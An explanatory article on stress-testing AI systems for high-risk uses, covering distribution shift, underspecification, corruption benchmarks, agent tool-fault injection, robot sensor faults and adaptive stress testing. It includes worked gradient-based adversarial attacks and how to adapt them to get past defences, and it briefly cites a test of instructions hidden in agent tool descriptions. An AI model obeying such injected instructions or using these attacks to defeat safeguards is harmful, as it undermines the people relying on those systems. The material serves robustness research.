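# Stress-testing AI systems for high-risk uses: finding failures, improving robustness and checking explanations

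## What a stress test of an AI system is

A stress test exposes an AI system to conditions harder than ordinary use to find where and how it fails. The conditions may be damaged sensors, hostile inputs, rare emergencies, or events outside the system's training data. Researchers run these tests because AI systems are usually scored on test data much like their training data, and that score gives little information about how a system will behave once conditions change.

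In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built image classifiers that told melanoma from ordinary moles as well as dermatologists did, or better. The researchers then rotated and flipped the photographs and altered their brightness and contrast, none of which changes the lesion. In one set of 101 lesions, photographed at a veterans' medical centre for remote consultation, 16 were classified differently in at least one altered copy. The results were worse for repeat photographs from the same clinic, where 24 of the 79 lesions with more than one picture were classified inconsistently. Standard training already includes rotated and relit copies of the images, so a developer might reasonably have expected the classifiers to handle these changes.

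Medicine, aviation, driving, power supply and banking are high-risk fields, where an error can kill people, damage their health, violate their rights or lose large sums of money. The skin-cancer model lacked robustness, the ability to keep acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. The changes need to be stated because, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) points out, evidence about one type of change does not carry over to every other type. For example, a classifier that tolerates noise may still fail in fog. Explainability is a separate property, the extent to which people can understand why a system produced an output.

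Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use, caused, for example, by a new hospital or a new model of camera. The operational design domain, a term from automated driving, is the stated conditions in which the developer intends the system to work, such as motorways in dry weather. A stress test can probe the edges of that domain or go past them. A failure inside the domain is a defect, but some failure is expected outside it, where it matters more that someone notices the system has left its domain.

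### Why an average score hides the problem

Developers usually evaluate a model on held-out data, examples that they set aside at random before training. Because the split is random, the held-out examples share the peculiarities of the training examples, such as their hospitals, cameras and record-keeping habits. A good score is therefore evidence only of how the model will perform on similar data. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, a 2025 review, cites an earlier survey in which 81% of published tests of radiology AI on outside data showed a decline in performance, and about a quarter showed a large one.

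Averaging also hides failures concentrated in a small group. If one group of patients makes up 5% of a test set, a model can be wrong about half of that group and lose only 2.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

The hidden group can also be far larger than 5%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to separate those with an abnormal finding from those without. They then tested the models on a fifth collection, from another hospital system. Across all 71,433 new images, models that did better on familiar data also did better on the new data, with a correlation of 0.86. On that evidence, a hospital would pick the model with the best score. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for a subset of the new images on which the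 pattern reversed, and found one of 55,000 images (77%) where the correlation was −0.60. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, and on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs.

An algorithm built to find a bad subset might always find one, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one group of models and checked the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so hard images alone don't explain the reversal. In a set of drawings and photographs, the same search found only a small subset, about 6% of the data. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the model with the best average performance could be the worst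 one for 6 to 75% of the new data. That claim is somewhat stronger than a negative correlation, which shows a tendency across many models.

### Underspecification

So far the problem lies in the test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, traced part of it to training. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Training looks for a model f with low expected error on data from the training distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], but many models may come close to the minimum. These models can behave very differently on other data, and the procedure does not distinguish between them. Which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of training.

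A simple epidemic model illustrates the point without a neural network. Let β be the daily rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both pairs of values fit the first weeks equally well, yet the standard equations put the peak at about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second.

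In a more familiar kind of failure, models trained on the same data tend to share a defect. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink around a suspicious lesion, and a model can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. Underspecification gives models trained by the same procedure different defects, so D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between models as well as a drop in their average score. They trained the same model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. Then they ran every copy through a stress test and measured how far the results diverged.

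In one experiment, researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. They then stress-tested the models on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. AUC varied more between models on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images in the standard test set. Smaller samples give noisier scores, but the researchers found that sample size probably could not explain the difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models gave nearly identical risk estimates for images from the four familiar cameras and clearly different estimates for images from the new one.

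This evidence comes from one camera and a few hundred images. A parallel experiment on skin type gave weaker evidence. Variation between models looked systematic in only one of the skin types examined (p = 0.03), and the researchers treated that result as exploratory. In a test on everyday photographs, fifty copies of a standard image classifier scored a mean of 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A stress-test result therefore applies only to the trained model that was tested, and may no longer hold if the developer retrains the model, even with the same procedure.

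Medical researchers do not agree on which procedures count as stress testing, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, and some equate it with the detection of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues use the term more broadly, for three kinds of test:

- A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as skin type, and compares performance across the subgroups.
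- A shifted evaluation measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. The unfamiliar camera is an example, and so are the pixelated photographs.
- A contrastive evaluation works on single cases. The tester makes a controlled change to one input and checks whether the output responds as it should, as Young and colleagues did when they rotated a photograph.

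The same change to the data can be used in more than one kind of test. D'Amour and colleagues took 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. In the records, they moved the recorded time of day by some hours and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They first used the changed records for a shifted evaluation, in which average performance fell and varied more between models. They also compared individual risk scores before and after the change. Two models that differed only in their random seed reversed their decisions at mostly different points in the patients' records, a difference that cannot be seen in the averages.

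### The parts of a stress test

Every stress test needs a system, a stressor with a stated severity, a baseline, a failure criterion and a stated range of conditions. Auditors need the same information to judge any claim of robustness. The five parts of the skin-cancer test are as follows.

| Part | In the skin-cancer test |
|---|---|
| System | One classifier with its decision threshold: it reports melanoma when the predicted probability exceeds 20.9% |
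| Stressor and severity | Rotation, horizontal flip, and set changes in brightness and contrast |
| Baseline | The verdict on the unaltered photograph of the same lesion |
| Failure criterion | The verdict on any altered copy differs from the baseline |
| Range of conditions | 101 lesions from one remote-consultation service |
| Result | 16 failures, or 15.8% |

The result depends heavily on the failure criterion. Suppose that rotating the image lowers one lesion's score from 23% to 19% and another's from 80% to 60%. Only the first counts as a failure, because it crosses the threshold, even though the second changes five times as much. Most changes were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points across three test sets, so lesions near the threshold affect the result most. The criterion also counts changes in both directions, even when the original verdict was wrong and the altered copy's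 was right. A clinic that worried mainly about missed cancers would count only melanomas that the system caught in the original image but missed in an altered copy.

A poor criterion can make a weak system look strong. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave seven language models clinical cases in a clean version and again as a patient might tell them, with noise, emotion and contradictions. On clean cases, five of the seven scored 39 out of 40 at judging clinical priority. In another task, the patient's story contradicted the clinical findings, for example by denying alcohol use despite laboratory evidence. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, reversed 27% of the judgements it had got right on the clean version, and a small model with extra medical training reversed 14 of 28. A compressed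 version of the Qwen3 model reversed only about 5% and so looked steadier than GPT-5, but it extracted far less from noisy stories, scoring 1.06 on the researchers' index against 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues conclude that the compressed model grasped too little of the facts for a contradiction to change its judgement. That is plausible, but their index also rewards brevity, so a long-winded answer would lower the score too.

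Severity is just as hard to set. A stressor that is too weak has no measurable effect, and one that is too strong creates images that no clinic would ever produce. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared simple changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and blur with a real change of X-ray scanner. The simple changes consistently understated the real loss of performance on one make of scanner and missed an improvement on the other. Across 18 trained models, the best of them had a correlation of 0.30 with the real effect, compared with 0.93 for images from a generative model that redrew each X-ray as if the other scanner had taken it. The gap is wide, although the 18 results are not fully independent.

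A test of a model alone will miss failures that arise between the model and the software around it, so it matters which system is tested. A pass is evidence only about the conditions tested. A test on a hundred skin lesions from one service does not show how the system handles blurred pictures or other skin diseases, and it provides very little evidence about failures that occur once in ten thousand cases.

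### What the practice borrows and what it promises

Stress testing comes from engineering. Engineers load a part beyond its normal working limits, often until it breaks, to learn how much it can safely bear and how it fails. Aircraft makers, for example, put large airframes through repeated cycles of simulated flight loads before certification. Software testers introduce faults into a system on purpose, which is called fault injection, or feed a program random or malformed inputs, which is called fuzzing. AI testers have adopted these methods, but a classifier's errors are harder to detect than a cracked beam or a crashed program. A classifier still returns a probability when it is wrong, so the tester has to know the right answer, or at least know that two answers should agree. Passing a severe test also does not guarantee that a classifier will pass a milder one. It may cope with a large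 rotation of an image but fail at a small one, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine.

Advocates of stress testing say that it makes systems more robust, because developers can repair the failures it exposes, and more explainable, because the pattern of failures reveals what a system relies on. The kidney models give some support to both claims. Changing the recorded time of day showed that the models used it, and in a preliminary trial D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamp from training without any loss of ordinary performance.

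Some researchers expect robustness and explanations to improve together. *Fluoroscopy-Guided Motion Management in Particle Therapy*, a 2026 review of X-ray tracking in cancer treatment, proposes a protocol that would test explanations alongside three forms of robustness. In *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, Kshirsagar argues that explanations improve human oversight, and that people's corrections then improve robustness over time. The article doesn't test this hypothesis experimentally. Kshirsagar adds that it depends on explanations being faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually determined the output. An explanation that is merely plausible may reassure a doctor while the model continues to rely on the wrong feature.

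## Damaging the inputs: graded faults and worst-case changes

Testers damage a system's inputs in two ways. They can imitate faults that occur in ordinary use, such as noise, fog, a blank field in a patient's record or a failed sensor, and make them worse step by step to see how the system's average performance changes. They can also test its worst case by calculating the most harmful change to each input within a size limit.

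### Graded corruption and the corruption error

In a graded test, the tester applies one kind of damage to every test input at several severities, scores the system at each and plots the scores against severity. The curve shows whether performance declines gently or collapses at some point. Comparing different kinds of damage is harder, because heavy fog hides more of a picture than a change in brightness does, whatever the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this problem in ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities each. They divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a corruption c, the corruption error is

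CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the tested model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage, and the average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error.

Suppose a classifier gets 30%, 38%, 46%, 56% and 70% of pictures wrong at the five levels of fog. These rates add up to 240. AlexNet's average error on fog is 81.9%, according to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), so its five rates add up to about 410. The classifier's corruption error for fog is 240/410, or 59%. ResNet-50, a standard classifier when Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote, had a corruption error of 66% on fog, which corresponds to an average error of about 54%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%.

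A low corruption error may only mean that a model makes fewer mistakes on all pictures, damaged or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on clean pictures from its error on damaged ones. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 was wrong 23.9% of the time and AlexNet 43.5%. Heavy JPEG compression raised ResNet-50's average error by about 23 percentage points and AlexNet's by about 17, though ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes. Across all the corruptions, they found almost no gain in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

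Image models have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's 7-billion-parameter model of the same name scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. That is far below both ResNet-50's scaled score of 76.7% and its plain error rate on the corrupted pictures, which averaged about 61%.

Severity levels need to be chosen and compared with care. *SwordBench* (2026) left out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hid the object, and an error on such a picture reveals little about the model. Levels of different corruptions are not comparable either, and how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, under 133 corrupted settings. On one set of 869 questions, severe darkening lowered nine models' scores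 by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild "glass blur", which imitates frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity.

Saxena and colleagues also replaced the AlexNet baseline with the score a model gets without the picture. One model, Molmo2-8B, answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with the picture and 40.0% without it, a difference of 48.4 points. The most harmful corruption lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that difference. This measure is useful because a model that guesses well from the question alone can look robust to damaged pictures when it hardly uses them.

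### Why combinations multiply the tests

Real faults often occur together. A lane detector may cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. Three kinds of damage at six levels each, counting zero as a level, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. One of these is the undamaged case, 15 have a single fault, 75 have two and 125 have three. Testing 10,000 pictures under every combination takes 2.16 million predictions. A fourth kind of damage raises the number of combinations to 1,296.

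Faults often interact, so testers can't reliably predict a model's accuracy under several faults by multiplying its accuracies under each one. If faults acted independently, a model that is right on 90% of pictures under one fault, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool, TestifAI, that learns the interactions by running every test with one or two faults. It then trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the model's accuracy from the severity levels of the faults. The forest can estimate accuracy for untested combinations of three or four faults. TestifAI also feeds in the pictures in batches of 100 and ends a test early once the results of successive batches stabilize.

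Arif and colleagues tried the tool on five tasks, including traffic signs and street scenes, and also ran every combination of faults to check the estimates. The estimates were off by less than 7% when averaged over a region of the test space, and the tool needed 60 to 80% fewer predictions. Most of the saving, 58%, comes from skipping the 125 three-fault tests. For single combinations, over 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true value. The largest error in the regional average was 10.9 points in the harshest region, where all three faults were at level 3 or above and the tool had run none of the tests.

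That accuracy is good enough to show a developer where to look, but not to accept a system that must be right 99% of the time. For that, the developer would have to run the combinations that matter most. The method also assumes that testing pairs of faults reveals most of the interactions. The estimates may miss problems that appear only when three faults coincide, so Arif and colleagues suggest spending a little of the budget on three-fault tests.

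An average over combinations also counts each one equally, however rare it is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that combinatorial test results are not valid without information about how often each condition occurs in use. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Similarly, a car's average over 216 kinds of bad weather does not predict its error rate on the road.

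### Breaking an agent's tools

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses outside tools, such as databases, simulators or control software. Its inputs include whatever those tools return. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power systems, vehicles, robots and communication networks, lists tool failures, missing information and delayed observations among the conditions that a robust agent must withstand. Testers create these conditions by fault injection, an idea they took partly from chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix, where engineers deliberately caused failures in their own running systems.

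Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a fault injector between agents and their tools. It produced six kinds of fault: small typing errors, wrong content, output of the wrong data type, an error message, a long delay, and a silent drop, where the reply never arrives. The researchers based the mix of faults on failures that users and developers reported in 1,774 public software projects. They then ran 25 tasks on two sizes of the same open model in three agent frameworks, with and without faults, for 1,350 runs in total.

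Faults cut the average task score, as judged by another language model, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished over 90% of the faulty runs, so most failures were poor answers rather than crashes, and a tester who counted only completed runs would have missed them. The larger model, with six times as many parameters, kept no larger a share of its normal score than the smaller one.

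These figures come from a severe test, in which 91% of the faults were permanent, so trying the tool again would not help, and some tasks may have become impossible. Part of the fall in the score therefore reflects lost information rather than bad handling of it. Iannillo and colleagues note that public bug reports over-represent lasting faults, and present the mix as a stress profile, not as an estimate of how often tools fail.

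Several details of the design affect what such a test measures:

- In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), each tool step fails with a set probability between 0 and 0.5. At a probability of 0.1, a task with two steps has a 19% chance of meeting at least one fault and a task with ten steps has a 65% chance, so the same setting is much harsher for long tasks.
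- In *AgentCheck* (2026), researchers replay a run with every tool response unchanged except one, which ties any difference in the outcome to that response. Across five agent set-ups, they found that the main weakness was silently wrong data and not crashes.
- *SSCBench* (2026) draws attention to what happens after the fault. A later tool call may show the agent the correct value, or nothing may ever contradict the false one. Two agents can end with the same wrong answer although only one of them had a chance to notice the error.

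### Degraded reports in a power grid

After a fault in a local power network, operators isolate the damaged section and switch as many customers as possible to other lines. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) gave this job to five small open language models in a simulator. They presented each of 800 cases with clean reports and with four kinds of degraded reports. In the degraded reports, sensors covered less of the network, and customer calls, fault indicators and inspection crews were more often wrong.

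Each attempt's score is its regret, R = (C − C\*) / (C₀ − C\*), where C is the cost of the power cuts under the agent's plan, C\* is the cost under the best plan that a search found, and C₀ is the cost of doing nothing. A regret of 0 means the agent's plan matched the best plan found, and 1 means it was no better than doing nothing. Average regret across the models ranged from 0.060 to 0.102 with clean reports and from 0.089 to 0.172 in the hardest setting. The median was 0 for every model, so at least half of the attempts matched the best plan. In the worst 5% of attempts, which a utility would miss if it looked only at typical cases, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and 1 for two others.

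A safety check tested each proposed connection against the simulated physics before it took effect. The check and the simulator's other rules blocked 15,706 actions, and 96.4% of these would have overloaded a line or broken another physical limit. The absence of accidents is therefore due more to the check than to the agents' judgement. The check also used the true state of the simulated grid, which a real operator never knows in full.

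Missing data can distort a comparison between methods as well as impair the methods themselves. *GENCO* (2026) compared a neural network with a standard statistical method for estimating the state of a grid from sparse and noisy measurements. It calculated accuracy only for cases in which the standard method reached a solution. The scores therefore exclude the cases in which that method failed, which became more common as measurements became sparser.

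Names of test conditions can mislead too. In the "stale" setting of Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's test, labels gave the reports' age as 45 minutes instead of 10, but the readings were current. The setting therefore shows how a model reacts to the label, but not how it makes decisions based on old data.

### Frozen cameras and stiff joints

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of old data directly in simulated robots. The study used two vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. The researchers either blacked out one of the robot's two cameras or froze it on its last picture. The results below are for one model, π0.5, with a fault in the wrist camera from the start of the task.

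| Wrist camera | Task completed | Moved another object | Pressed hard on something for several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

Both faults are disastrous for task completion, but the frozen camera is much more dangerous because the robot kept pushing into its surroundings. Its commands were nearly identical to normal ones at first, since the frozen picture was still almost correct, but they went wrong as the picture became outdated. Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a real robot, with only ten trials per condition. The robot failed every trial with a faulty wrist camera. When the other camera was black, it succeeded in nine trials, but in two of those it touched something it should not have. One measure of joint movement did not follow the pattern from the simulator.

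Faults can also occur in the robot's body. The fault injector in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) covers motor, sensor and gripper faults at four levels of severity, from minor to critical. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, restricted one joint of a simulated arm at a time. The same π0.5 model succeeded 96.6% of the time with an undamaged arm. Its average success rate fell to 61.3% and then 56.6% as they tightened the restriction, and to 48.4% when they locked the joint completely. The robot never succeeded with one of the joints locked, but still succeeded 87% of the time with another locked.

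A locked joint can put a task physically out of reach, so Jo and colleagues also tried extra friction, which leaves every position reachable. The success rate still fell, to 55.1% at the highest friction. In another experiment, they locked a joint for a while and then released it. The longer the fault had lasted, the less often the robot recovered, because it had drifted into positions unlike those in its training.

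### Calculating the worst change

Fog and broken cameras are not aimed at any particular model. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by calculation, so that a given system gets it wrong. Let x be the input, y the correct answer, f the model and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The tester looks for the change δ that solves

max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

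The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the limit on that size. Testers often use the largest change to any single feature as the norm, so ε = 0.01 allows every pixel to change by up to 1% of its range.

Trying every δ is impossible, so testers use the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each feature. The gradient-sign method moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

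δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

Suppose a model with two features calculates z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and reports disease when z is above 0. A patient with the disease has x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, so z = 1.8 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the model is right. The loss for this patient rises as z falls, so the tester lowers z by reducing x₁, which has a positive weight, and increasing x₂, which has a negative one. If each feature can change by at most ε = 0.1, the features become 0.5 and 0.6, z becomes 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the model misses the disease. The shift in z is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, so any limit above 0.3/5 = 0.06 is enough to change the answer.

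Random changes of the same size are much less harmful. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the four possible combinations changes the answer. The gap widens with the number of features. Suppose a linear model has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel moves by 0.01, which is too little to see. In the calculated change, these small effects add up and shift the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.01, a hundred times less.

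For a linear model, one gradient step finds the exact worst case. A deep network is curved, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide further away. The repeated form of the attack, projected gradient descent, takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y))].

Here α is the step size, and Π brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, used ten steps of ε/4 each, so without the projection a pixel could have moved by up to 2.5ε. It also kept each pixel within the valid range of image values.

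*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) tested a simple one-step gradient attack on DenseNet121, an image classifier, using 150 medical cases and 15 sizes of change. Without an attack, the classifier was right in 89.3% of cases. At the smallest size, which allowed each pixel to change by at most 2.1% of its range, accuracy fell to 62.0% (95% confidence interval 54.2 to 69.8%). Accuracy was 43.3% at a limit of 15%, and 34.7% at a limit of 30%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The sample is small and covers a single model, but the first drop is far larger than chance could explain.

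### Weak attacks and false assurance

An attack may fail because it is weak, not because the model is robust. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier that was correct on 81.48% of clean images. At the same limit of 0.1, its accuracy fell to 17.09% under an attack with one gradient step and to 2.00% under an attack with ten smaller steps. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the attack. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower it. The same caution applies to the 62.0% in the medical test.

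Some defences block the gradient calculation without removing the weakness. Suppose the developer of the two-feature model rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before calculating z. A tiny change in a feature now usually has no effect on z, so the gradient is zero. The gradient-sign method then makes no change, and the tester reports that the model withstood the attack. The tester can adapt the attack by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, then running the altered input through the complete system. The altered features are 0.5 and 0.6, as before. Rounding does not change these values, so z is −0.2 and the model misses the disease again.

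The tester has to make a similar adjustment for each defence. If a defence resizes pictures at random, the attack should average the gradient over many random sizes. If a separate detector rejects suspicious inputs, the attack should search for a change that fools both the model and the detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that new defences often fell quickly to new attacks, with some exceptions for small images. A claim of robustness therefore deserves little confidence unless the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to defeat it.

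### The dispute over attacks without an attacker

Some systems are unlikely to be attacked, such as a program that replaces the human reader when engineers choose a CT scanner's settings. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that invisible changes of size 0.01 were enough to make such a program, trained on 30,000 CT images, misclassify an image. Researchers disagree about whether a result like this is cause for concern.

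Critics consider worst-case testing unrealistic. Scanner noise is not calculated from the model's gradient, and in the 10,000-pixel example the chance that random changes all point in the harmful direction is one in 2 to the power of 10,000. Wiesbrock argues that testers can probably always find counterexamples, and that a single one doesn't prove a system defective. If it errs once in 10,000 cases, its users may be satisfied. Saxena and colleagues add that ordinary damage, such as resizing a picture, can account for most of the risk of large failures when there is no attacker. On this view, a tester who concentrates on calculated attacks neglects the failures that users will meet.

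Those who defend using the attacks in such settings treat them as a way to establish a bound. If the worst change within the limit doesn't alter the answer, no other change within that limit will, whether it comes from noise, compression or a rounding error. In the two-feature model, no disturbance below 0.06 per feature can reverse that patient's diagnosis. Testing a list of plausible faults cannot establish such a bound, because the list may be incomplete.

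The argument is sound, but it requires the true maximum. An attack on a deep network can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't show that the change it found is the worst one or rule out failures from changes it didn't try. Verification software can prove that no failure exists within a given limit, and Arif and colleagues see it as a complement to testing for selected parts of the test space.

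The limit also excludes much ordinary damage. The largest limit in the ZACH-ViT tests let each pixel change by 8 of 255 brightness levels. Brightening a whole picture by a tenth of the scale changes every pixel by about 25 levels, and fog or a blacked-out camera changes far more. A model proven safe within the 8-level limit could still fail on any of these. Where nobody stands to gain from an error, graded faults weighted by how often they occur are therefore a better guide to harm in use. A calculated attack is mainly useful for showing how small a change can alter a particular answer.

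Work on deliberate attacks may still help against ordinary faults. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed made a classifier's answers substantially more stable under common disturbances. The assumption that there is no attacker also needs checking case by case, especially for agents that read text from outside sources. *AgentCheck* cites a test in which harmful instructions hidden in tool descriptions succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent.

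## Searching a simulator for the likeliest failures

A calculated attack changes one input and checks one answer, but some failures develop over a series of events. Two aircraft might collide because one pilot turns and the other responds a few seconds late to an automated warning to climb. To find such failures, a tester has to search through sequences of events, and there are far too many to try them all. If the wind alone could take ten values each second, a 40-second encounter could unfold in 10⁴⁰ ways. Running a simulator with random events doesn't help much, because a mature system almost never fails in ordinary conditions.

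Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program, called an agent, to find events that make a system fail in simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and applies it to aircraft. The simulator contains the system under test and its environment. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, another pilot's turn, a pedestrian's step or an error in a sensor reading. The system responds, the simulator advances to the next step, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over thousands of runs, the agent learns which disturbances lead to failure.

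### The objective and the reward

Finding just any failure is often too easy. An oncoming car can always swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most probable path to a failure. If sₜ is the state of the simulator at time t, xₜ the disturbance, and E the set of failure states, the agent has to solve

max p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), with s_T in E.

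Here p(x | s) is the probability of a disturbance in a given state, which testers estimate from data or expert judgement. The reward has three parts:

- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty of −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance, for example how far apart the aircraft were at their closest
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each step before the end.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The miss distance guides the agent before it has found any failure, because the agent can tell from it that a run in which the aircraft passed 300 metres apart was closer to failure than one in which they passed 2 kilometres apart.

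The table compares three invented paths of three steps each, with a bonus of 100.

| Path | Probability of each step | Ending | Sum of logs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flying | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Miss by 40 units | −2.08 | −42.08 |
| One violent swerve | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0001 | Collision | −10.60 | 89.40 |
| Three mild deviations | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Collision | −6.91 | 93.09 |

The mild deviations score highest because their combined probability is 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 40,000 for the swerve. But the bonus has to be large enough. Without it, an ordinary flight that missed by only 2 units would score −4.08, more than either collision, and the agent would learn to produce near misses.

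Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the probability of the most likely failure is also an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. As with calculated attacks, the bound holds only if the search has found the true maximum. They warn that the search can settle on a local maximum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. The bound does not apply to the total risk, since ten thousand different failure paths, each with a probability of one in a million, add up to 1%.

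### Searching sealed software through its random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues its collision-avoidance prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state. Most searches need to save a promising state and return to it later, which such a program does not allow. The researchers used random seeds instead. A simulator's chance events come from a number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The agent chooses a seed at each step, and the simulator turns it into a disturbance. Replaying the same list of seeds recreates the same encounter, so the search can save the list instead of the hidden state.

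The agent chooses the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a branching record of the choices it has tried. Each run has four stages:

1. The agent starts at the beginning of the encounter and picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed this seed in earlier runs, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the agent has tried this seed here. The second term favours seeds that it has rarely tried.
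2. At some points it tries a new seed instead. A formula limits how many it may try. With the settings in the aircraft study, a point with 100 visits can have about 25 seeds. Without a limit, the agent would keep trying new seeds and learn little about any of them.
3. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the reward to update the averages along the path, and keeps a record of the best path so far.

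The simulator only has to return the probability of each step, the miss distance, and whether a failure has occurred. The tester doesn't need access to the code of the system being tested.

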